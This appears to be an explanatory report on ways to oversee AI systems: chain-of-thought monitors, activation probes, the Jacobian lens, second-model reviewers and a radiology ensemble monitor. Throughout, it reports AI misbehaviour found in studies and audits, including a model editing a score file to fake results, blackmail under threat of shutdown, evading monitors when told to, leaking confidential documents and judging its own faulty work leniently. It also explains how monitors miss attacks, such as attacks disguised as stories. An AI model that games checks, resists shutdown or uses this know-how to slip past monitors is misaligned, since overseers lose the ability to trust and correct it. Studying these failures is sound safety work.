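Two human judges agreed with each other moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with either of them was only about 0.15, so the material contained useful information that the jury failed to use. When the researchers told the jury to require quoted evidence from the code, it made the opposite mistake and labelled almost nothing correct.

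Li and colleagues accept that newer models might do better. Judging a technical argument is also harder than spotting a stated plan to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of how well monitors catch open misconduct.

The second experiment tested whether a monitor's success implies that the reasoning it reads is faithful. The researchers took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. One question asked what a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem illustrated. DeepSeek-14B correctly chose pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" favoured that answer.

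A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly separated all 11 cases in which the false claim had changed the answer from the 11 in which it hadn't. With so few cases, even a monitor that was wrong one time in ten would get a perfect score about 10% of the time. More importantly, a rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 right, because every changed case ended in the expert's wrong option and every other case in the correct one. The monitor's score therefore didn't show that the reasoning had helped. The test was weak in a similar way to CatchBench, on which trivial rules also did well.

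Seven further tests failed to find a specific place inside the model that controlled the effect. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of the cases examined, but that doesn't prove it described how the claim influenced the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that a university using this model as a tutor could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

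An overseer who only wants to catch misconduct needs monitorability more than faithfulness. If the coding agent writes that it will skip the tests and then skips them, the warning is useful even if the text leaves out much of the computation. A monitor can fail because the text lacked the information or because the monitor failed to use it, a distinction Li and colleagues cite from work by Anwar and others. Better instructions can reduce the second kind of error, as they did for Yang and colleagues' detector, but they cannot recover information the evaluated system never wrote down.

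Companies often release a summary in place of the raw reasoning, and a summary can remove the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs. OpenAI reports that during the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cybersecurity runs.

### Less to read in newer models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure this, OpenAI has a second model answer questions about what the tested model did, and compares the answers with known facts. For example, researchers add a hint to a task and ask the monitor whether it changed the tested model's answer. The score combines both kinds of error:

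score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

Monitors given only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors given only the actions scored higher on Astra, but those given both still generally scored lower. The main cause was that Astra's reasoning is shorter, more often empty, and more likely to omit the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

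In a few tests, the gap remained even then. In one set of health questions, a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them independently of that change. *MonitorBench*, a benchmark that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites, found a similar weakness. Monitors did worse when a hint mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it.

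When the coding agent writes shorter reasoning, a monitor's failure to find a problem is less reassuring. Suppose that 10% of the agent's runs are faulty, and that its reasoning reveals the problem in 60% of faulty runs and wrongly suggests a problem in 1% of sound runs. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 4%. If the agent writes less and reveals the problem in only 20% of faulty runs, the chance falls only to about 8%.

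This also complicates comparisons between models. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI treats this as evidence that Astra behaves better, but some of the difference could arise because the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's misconduct. To explain the whole difference, that share would have to be about half what it is for GPT-5.6 Sol.

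A further concern is controllability, or how reliably a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can do this might also be able to disguise its intentions. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of reasoning chains 10,000 characters long, which OpenAI found encouraging. In chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and, by September, Astra 60.9%. Longer chains are harder to control, so the March figure isn't directly comparable, but the rise across the last three models is steep.

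Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without written reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes this way. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

Despite these findings, the written reasoning is still useful to monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside ordinary-looking text, so misconduct that requires long reasoning should still leave traces. But Astra sometimes avoided detection when researchers told it to, so when a model is trying to conceal misconduct, a chain of thought that shows none is weak evidence that none occurred. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests from a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, models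 with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, and that the researchers treat this control as only an indirect sign of risk.

That study links the decline in transparency to design, training methods and computing costs, as well as to greater ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company handling millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the larger one.

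A model's design may matter more for monitoring in future. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal states through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing text. OpenAI is confident that this design did not cause the rise in controllability. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that overseers could lose this source of information entirely if models stop writing out their reasoning, and proposes that developers disclose how monitorable their models are.

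OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything.

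## Reading the system's internal states

A language model splits text into tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer changes these numbers, called activations, through arithmetic that uses information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's activations to pick the next token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and passes 8,192 activations per token from each layer to the next.

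A single activation usually means little to a person, but a pattern across thousands of them can show, for example, which language a text is in. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for one such pattern.

### How a probe works

The simplest probe takes the activations from one layer, h, and an equally long list of weights, w:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Adding b shifts this sum, and σ maps the result to a score from 0 to 1. The probe raises a flag if the score is above a chosen threshold.

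Suppose a probe is used to detect signs that the coding agent represents its repair as incomplete, and that h has only three activations: 2, −1 and 0.5. With weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8, and b = −0.6, the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 1, which gives a score of about 0.73. This score would raise a flag at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms.

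The weights come from training on labelled examples, here transcripts in which the agent did or did not notice that its work was unfinished. People or another model can label them. A program runs each example through the agent's model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores are close to 1 for one group and 0 for the other. This doesn't change the agent's model. The developer then measures the errors on new examples and sets the threshold.

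A transcript has many tokens, so the probe must also combine their activations. It can average them or, in an "attention" probe, learn how much weight to give each token.

The overseer sees a score or an alert. A model that reads the chain of thought can quote the sentence it flagged, but a probe's output doesn't include an explanation, so someone still has to examine the transcript.

### Finding conversations where a mistake could do harm

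*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice.

GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts, based on pairs of situations. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's pupils are losing interest in composting. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped texts with middling or uncertain ratings. They also removed texts that relied on telltale words, because a probe could learn to detect those words instead of the stakes.

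The six test sets were quite different from the training texts. They included medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Given a random pair of texts, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, the probe scored the high-stakes one higher about 92% of the time, down from more than 99% on texts like those it was trained on. Monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well, and those built from larger models did better. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

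The probe's main advantage is that it requires little computation. It needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion to read the same text, or a million times as many. This comparison excludes the computation that produces the activations, which is fair only if the company is already running the model they come from. It also excludes the computation needed to train either monitor.

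A catch rate of 43% is too low for a monitor used alone, and in ordinary use most of its alerts would be false. Half of the texts in the test sets were high-stakes, but the share in real traffic might be far smaller. If 100 conversations in 100,000 were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them and 999 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

The researchers also found prompts that the probe scored wrongly. It gave a high score to a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and a low one after they deleted the word "emergency". It gave too low a score to a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its accuracy noticeably.

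### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Because probes use little compute but are not very accurate, developers often combine them with a language model in a cascade. The probe scores every case, passes those below a lower threshold, and flags those above an upper threshold. The language model examines only the cases in between.

McKenzie and colleagues tested a cascade that sent the texts with probe scores nearest the median to a language model and then averaged the two scores. An 8-billion-parameter monitor that read every text did no better than a cascade in which it read only the 40% nearest the median. Some combinations did better than either part alone, which suggests that probes and language models make partly different mistakes. But adding the weakest language model, with 1 billion parameters and no special training, made the results much worse than using the probe alone.

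A cascade also keeps the probe's confident mistakes, so it needs random reviews of unflagged cases, like other two-stage monitors.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced a harder version of the task when it built probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble legitimate security work. For example, someone who asks how to break into a database may be planning an attack, while someone who asks how a well-known breach happened is usually doing research.

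The company didn't want to disturb ordinary users, so the researchers chose thresholds using an error score in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. False alarms on harmless security questions counted less than either.

They trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, which they made by adding a request to large amounts of program code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Two standard designs failed almost completely on the long attacks:

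| Monitor | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

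The averaging probe fails because a harmful request of a few dozen tokens barely changes the average over hundreds of thousands. The researchers' preferred design instead scores every run of ten tokens and takes the highest score. This can cause false alarms, since a longer text offers more chances for a high score. One related design, which took the highest-scoring single tokens, flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

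The last column of the table shows a weakness that the new design did not fix. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the preferred probe missed more than two in five. However, on a collection of known tricks for getting past safeguards, the probe missed only 2.4% while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%, so which monitor is better depends on the kind of attack.

The researchers then combined the preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to the larger model, the weighted error was lower than for either monitor alone. But the error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the settings compared, so the apparent ranking of combined and single monitors may not hold up on new data. The saving is more certain, because the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitor.

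Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini products. They studied only the prompts users send, so their results don't show how well a probe would detect misconduct by the model itself, such as the coding agent hiding an unfinished repair.

### Showing the readings to users

The readings from Google's probes go to the company that runs the model, whereas a Harvard project tried showing such readings to the person using the chatbot. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe TalkTuner, a chat window they built with a panel that displays the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each estimate comes with a percentage and changes as the conversation goes on. The user can also override an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

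The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, Meta's open model. To train the probes, they had language models write thousands of conversations in which the imagined user had a known age, gender, education or status. For each reading, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's latest message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applied the probe to the activations at its last token. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on invented conversations left out of training.

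They were less accurate with real people. Nineteen participants used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the panel was correct about 78% of the time on age, gender and education. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. Most participants were students or researchers with scientific or technical backgrounds, so other users might get different results.

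Even when a reading was wrong about the user, it could help explain the chatbot's behavior. One man had not mentioned his gender, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The panel was apparently displaying the model's classification accurately, since this explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses.

The controls exposed behaviour that participants could not have found in a single conversation. When one man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and then set his status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after telling the model they were male.

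Participants trusted the chatbot more when its inferences about them were accurate, but finding stereotyped answers often reduced their trust. They rated their desire to see the readings at 6.1 out of 7 on average, although seven worried about privacy and five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot inferred about them. Advertisers could also use these readings to target users.

### Whether a readable state drives behaviour

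A probe can find information that the model holds but doesn't use. For instance, the coding agent's activations might reveal that the user writes in British English, even if this doesn't affect the repair. To find out whether a state affects the model's behavior, researchers change the state and observe the result.

Chen and colleagues did this with two sets of probes. One set read the activations after the added sentence about the user, and the other read them at the end of the user's own message. The first set was slightly better at identifying the user's attributes, but the second was better at changing the answers when the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction of each probe's weights. The more accurate probes were therefore a worse guide to what influenced the chatbot. Pushing along the second set's weights produced the intended change in 93 to 100% of questions,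 depending on the attribute, compared with 80 to 93% for the first.

A newer method translates activations into words and doesn't need a labelled example for each concept. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic and call it the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later:

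J = average of ∂h(final layer) ÷ ∂h(this layer)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here J measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would alter those at the final layer, averaged over 1,000 varied texts. W is the model's table for converting final activations into a score for every token it can write. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that describes the state.

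Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the model was using the state they had read.

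Changing a readable internal state affects Claude's behaviour on some tasks but not others. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and, in the same way, replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. Claude then identified the language as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

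In audits, the lens has sometimes revealed what a model left out of its output. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation".

Another test gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. But an overseer who saw only the original result would have trusted the model too much.

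The method has important limits:

- It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the reader has to connect them.
- Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.
- The patterns it finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised form of misconduct might not pass through them.

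The words also need interpretation. "Fake" appeared both when the model was inventing something and when it had noticed someone else doing so. The audit examples show that the lens can reveal misconduct, but not how often it misses misconduct or raises false alarms. Other methods produce whole sentences about a model's activations, but they take more compute and are more likely to include made-up details.

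Anthropic developed the lens and tested it mainly on its own models, but it published the code and invited comment from outsiders. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes work by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicating some of the findings on an open model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now offers an interactive demonstration of the lens on open models. Like TalkTuner, it lets people outside a model's developer see readings of the model's internal states, although the lens's ranked list of words takes more skill to interpret than TalkTuner's percentage beside "age".

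### How independent the evidence is

Activations are harder for a system to falsify than a report or a chain of thought, because the system doesn't compose them for a reader. But it does have some control over them. When researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, the concept appeared in the lens less than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more than when they never mentioned it. Attackers may have more success, since McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which inputs designed to evade probes got past them.

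The evidence still depends on what the system knows and how it understands its task. A probe might detect concealment if the coding agent notices that its repair is incomplete and hides this. But if the agent wrongly believes that the repair is correct, it isn't concealing anything, and rerunning the tests would be more useful. Jokes sometimes lowered the probe's scores for dangerous requests, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the monitored model itself may have misunderstood the intent. Giving the agent a false test result would mislead a probe in the same way, because the agent's activations depend on its input.

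A probe's results also depend on who supplied the labels. In the high-stakes study, GPT-4o labelded both the training texts and the test sets, so the 92% figure measures how well the probe agrees with GPT-4o. The researchers' own ratings offer some reassurance about those labels, since they matched GPT-4o's in about 87% of the cases checked and each other's in only 78%. But a probe that repeated GPT-4o's mistakes would still be scored as correct on those cases. Google used security experts' labels for its short prompts about cyberattacks, which makes that probe less dependent on the judgement of a language model. Someone also has to decide in advance what a probe should detect, and a probe for cyberattacks will not detect a coding agent that lies about its tests.

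The hardest condition to meet is that the monitor's interests be separate from those of the company that supplies the system. A probe needs access to the model's activations, which is why Chen and colleagues chose an open model. The programmer who rents her coding agent from a company normally receives only the agent's text. The company could also send her a probe's score, but it would choose the probe, the labels and the threshold. She could not check the score without access to the activations, which outside assessors also have to negotiate.

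## A second model as reviewer or second opinion

A programmer who can't see her coding agent's activations can ask another model to review its work. The second model needs only the task, the evidence and perhaps the agent's answer, so this works even if the agent's maker reveals nothing about its internals. How much the programmer learns depends on what the second model reads before it judges and how much of its judgement she sees.

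| Design | What the second model receives | What the overseer can receive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | The task, the first answer and sometimes the evidence behind it | A list of faults, a score or a corrected answer | One review |
| Unseen answer | The task and the evidence, without the first answer | Two answers to compare | A second attempt at the whole task |
| Panel | The same as for an unseen answer, given to several models | The first answer with a level of confidence | Several attempts, and past cases with known answers |

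Of these, a critic needs the fewest resources. When reviewing the agent's repair to the payment service, it might detect that the new code charges a customer twice if a connection drops. It could find this fault even if it couldn't have written the repair itself, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding one.

However, the answer can anchor the critic, pulling its judgement towards that answer. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, which here includes the first model's conclusion and its choice of what to discuss. If the agent's repair and explanation deal only with card payments, the critic may check those carefully and never consider bank transfers. Anchoring might explain why the jury of three models in the experiment by Li and colleagues accepted a false claim about zero bytes, but the jury may also have lacked the knowledge to spot the mistake.

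A second model that never sees the first model's answer can't be anchored by it. If its repair handles bank transfers and the first model's doesn't, comparing the two reveals the gap. But the second model has to explore the code, find the fault and fix it, which takes about as much work as the first repair.

Someone also has to compare the two answers. This is simple for a yes-or-no question, but two correct repairs may share almost no code. The programmer could run both on the same payments and examine only the payments where the results differ. Two research reports can't be tested this way, so a person or a third model has to compare them.

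A panel suits questions with a few fixed answers. A program counts how many members give the same answer as the evaluated system and divides by the size of the panel. The result is a level of agreement, not the probability that the answer is right. If four of five members agree with the system, the chance of an error could be 2% or 40%, depending on how often such panels have been wrong before.

### Five networks that check brain-scan software

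Radiology offers a detailed example of a panel. Hospitals use commercial software to look for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage) on CT scans. They see the software's verdict but not its training data or internal workings. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Stanford's radiology department, describes an "Ensembled Monitoring Model" that checks such software from outside.

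The monitor consists of five neural networks with different architectures. The researchers trained each one on 18,370 head scans from a public competition held in 2019. Each network reads the same scan as the commercial software and decides whether there is a bleed. The monitor then converts the number of networks that agree with the software into one of three levels of confidence:

| Software's verdict | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
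|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

"Similar" means that the radiologist should trust the verdict about as much as the software's verdicts in general. Radiologists helped choose these thresholds, based on how accurate the software was at each level of agreement. The researchers don't mention using a separate set of scans to choose them, so the thresholds may fit their own scans better than another hospital's.

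The monitor has separate evidence because its networks read the scan itself, not the software's output. The hospital department that built the monitor also has separate interests from the company that sells the software. The monitor's judgement is only partly separate, because all five networks learned from the same scans and the researchers don't know whether the software's maker used them too.

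Researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The software was wrong on 592 scans, or about 20%. Nearly all of these errors were missed bleeds.

| Software's verdict | Networks | Software right | Software wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 632 | 21 | 3% |
| Bleed | At least 1 disagrees | 151 | 39 | 21% |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 847 | 117 | 12% |
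| No bleed | At least 1 disagrees | 697 | 415 | 37% |

The software was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one network disagreed with it, and on 8.5% of those where all five agreed. All five agreed most often when the bleed was large or the brain was clearly normal.

All five networks also agreed with 138 of the software's mistakes, mostly on scans that showed either a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one. In these cases the monitor would have signalled that the radiologist should be more confident in a wrong verdict, which Fang and colleagues say could increase the risk of misdiagnosis. These failures make up 23% of the software's errors, which are what the monitor is meant to catch. The 4% that Fang and colleagues report, and that Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* repeats, is a share of all scans, most of which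 the software read correctly.

If the networks had erred independently of the software and of each other, so many shared mistakes would have been very unlikely. For example, if each network were wrong on one scan in five, all five would repeat a given mistake by the software only about one time in 3,000.

### When the monitor helped

The researchers estimated how much accuracy would improve if radiologists re-examined every scan marked "decreased confidence" and always corrected the software's mistakes. They didn't test radiologists using the monitor, so these gains are upper limits. The gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% correct counts as a 10% gain. The rate of needless reviews is the share of all scans that the monitor flagged even though the software was right.

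| Share of scans with a bleed | Gain when software reports a bleed | Needless reviews | Gain when software reports no bleed | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% gain looks impressive partly because the software does badly where bleeds are rare. Its error rates imply that when 5% of scans show a bleed, about 46% of the bleeds it reports are real. The reviews would raise that share to about 63%.

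When the software reports no bleed, the monitor's value depends heavily on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues concluded that the gain clearly outweighed the false alarms only when 30% of scans showed a bleed. According to the preprint, the hospital found bleeds in 35% of inpatient scans, 9% of outpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans. By that count, these alerts would be most useful for inpatients, although Stanford Medicine's summary associates rates as high as 30% with emergency departments.

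The study's comparison also gives a missed bleed the same weight as a needless review. In 1,000 scans of which 50 show a bleed, the software would miss about 20. The study's figures imply that the monitor would flag about four of those 20, along with 14 scans that the software had read correctly. A hospital might accept 14 extra reviews to find four bleeds. The other 16 missed bleeds would not be flagged, so radiologists would still need to read the unflagged scans carefully.

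The reliability of full agreement also depends on how common bleeds are. In the test, the software was wrong on 12% of the scans where it reported no bleed and all five networks agreed. If the software and the networks kept the same error rates, that figure would fall to about 3% in a clinic where 15% of scans show a bleed. A hospital therefore can't use another's confidence levels without checking them against its own cases.

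Adding more networks generally helped the monitor detect errors, and four or five were enough to get most of the benefit. More training scans also helped, up to about 10,000. The researchers got similar results with an open-source detector, which they trained on half of the competition scans, using the other half to train the monitor.

A follow-up policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the monitor performed differently by gender, age and race, probably because the training scans did not represent all patients equally well. It also says that each new medical use needs its own labelled training data. A hospital with such a monitor can track agreement over time. A sudden drop could be an early sign, before anyone knows which verdicts were wrong, that a new scanner or a change in patients has made the software less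 reliable.

### One corrected report or two separate ones

Microsoft's Researcher, a Copilot agent that searches the web and a company's own files, applies similar ideas to written reports. In March 2026, Microsoft announced Critique and Council, two ways to use a second model in Researcher, in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

With Critique, one of OpenAI's GPT models does the research and writes a draft. Anthropic's Claude then looks for unreliable sources, gaps and claims without proper citations, and produces an improved version. Microsoft says this happens before the user receives the report.

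With Microsoft's Council, a GPT agent and a Claude agent research the same question at the same time, and each writes a complete report. Another model then summarises where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. The user can check the summary against both full reports, which are kept beside it.

Suppose the GPT draft puts a market's growth at 12%, and Claude finds a source that puts it at 4%. With Critique, Claude might change the figure to 4%, and the user would see no sign that the models had disagreed. If 12% was correct, the review has introduced an error that the user has no particular reason to look for. With Council, the user would see both figures and could compare their sources. Critique may still produce better reports on average, but it doesn't show the user which claims are in doubt.

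Critique and Council are both part of an early-access programme. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Critique runs by default once a company's administrator has enabled Anthropic's models, but users have to select Council. Users who leave the settings alone therefore get Critique, which hides disagreement. Council is probably more expensive to run because it produces two full reports and a summary, although Microsoft gives no costs.

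The performance figures come from Microsoft, which tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. TechRadar's *Microsoft and OpenAI are making AI research tools smarter* reports a score of 57.4%. Microsoft says this was 7 points higher than the best system in the original DRACO paper, a Perplexity research agent that used Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* notes that the comparison left out OpenAI's newer research agent, based on GPT-5.

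Microsoft also compared Critique with Researcher using a single model, which better shows the review's value. With the review, scores rose by 3.33 points for breadth and depth and 3.04 for presentation, but only 2.58 for factual accuracy. The announcement gives no scores for Council, so it offers no evidence on whether people make better decisions with two reports than with one corrected report.

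### When a model judges its own action

Microsoft pairs models from different companies, though the models may still share many mistakes. Developers often have the coding agent's own model review its work, which is cheaper. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the result of such a review can depend on where the work appears in the conversation.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it. Experiments on this bias covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the fresh-context version, a user's message presented an action and asked the model to rate it. In another version, the same action appeared as the model's own earlier turn before the user asked for a rating. In a third, the model acted and rated its action in a single reply.

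The main experiments used four datasets:

- Repairs to real software, which the models rated for correctness. The software's tests showed which repairs worked.
- Repairs to code in which the researchers had planted comments encouraging unsafe practices. They kept only the repairs that had followed this advice, and asked the models to rate the risk or decide whether to approve them.
- 200 situations in which an agent uses a computer, including phishing emails and fake malware warnings. The models judged fixed actions that they had not produced themselves.
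- A simulated office in which a model, under threat of replacement, could email confidential documents to outsiders.

On software repairs, the fresh-context monitor rated a working repair above a faulty one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the repair was the model's own earlier turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the repair in one reply. The scores of faulty repairs rose most, so the bias was most harmful for the repairs a monitor most needs to catch. In one of the settings with unsafe code, the monitor became five times as likely to approve a repair that had followed the planted advice.

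Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Changes this large in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias.

Naming the author alone had little effect. Khullar and colleagues presented unsafe code in a fresh context and told the model that it had written the code. The average rating was usually within half a point, on a ten-point scale, of the rating when they named another model or nobody. Removing the author's name from a review request is therefore unlikely to help much, but moving the work to a new conversation avoids most of the problem.

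Developers can easily overlook this bias because it is usually strongest when a model judges work it actually produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's repairs as if they were its own, it still ranked 99% of pairs correctly. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent only on stock examples could therefore think the review works well, then get worse results on the agent's own code.

The effect doesn't hold in every setting. In the computer-use situations, ratings shifted even though the models had not produced the actions. But when the models judged the harmfulness of essays written by others, seven of the ten were harsher on essays presented as their own. Khullar and colleagues suggest that having produced something acts like a commitment that affects later judgement, but they leave the cause to future research. Their tasks were short, so the size of the bias in an agent that has worked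 for hours is unknown.

The weaker format takes less computation, which gives developers a reason to keep using it. The agent's model has already processed the conversation, and the system can store that work and reuse it for a follow-up question. A monitor in a fresh context has to read the material again.

A fresh context also can't give the model knowledge it lacks. The second instances that Kaddour and colleagues used as reviewers were badly overconfident despite their fresh context.

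Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing when comparing answers, is a related problem that can also persist in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wataoka and others, who traced it to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. Spiliopoulou and others found in 2025 that the preference extends to models from the same family. Some of it may be justified, since a strong model's answers may be better. But Chen and others, using questions with checkable answers, found in 2025 that self-preference caused a disproportionate share of errors when the judging model's own answer was wrong.

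Microsoft's benchmark result may partly reflect self-preference, because the judge, GPT-5.2, was comparing reports that had started as GPT drafts with reports from a rival based on Claude. A judge from a third company would have been a useful check.

### Setting up the reviewer

The experiments on self-attribution give the programmer good reason to have her agent's work reviewed in a new conversation, whichever model she uses. The harness can open one automatically and present the repair as material from a user. It should also pass on her original instructions, because a reviewer that doesn't know what she asked for may flag changes she wanted.

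The reviewer should receive the original evidence, including the code before and after the repair and the full test output with its exit codes. The agent's summary is a poor substitute because a reviewer can't notice what the summary leaves out. If the programmer also wants the agent's explanation reviewed, she could ask the second model to list what a correct repair must handle before she shows it the explanation. This should reduce anchoring with less work than a second repair, although none of these studies tested it.

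When the agent and the reviewer disagree, the programmer should be able to see both judgements and the evidence for each. A tool that corrects the work automatically, as Critique does, could keep the first draft and list the changes that affect its conclusions. People don't always respond well to a second opinion, and too many minor disagreements would waste the programmer's time, so the tool needs a threshold for reporting them that suits how common faults are in her work. When reviewers agree, the tool should report how often such verdicts have been wrong. "All five agree, and 12% of such verdicts were wrong" would give a radiologist more information than "increased confidence".

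## How far two models' mistakes are really separate

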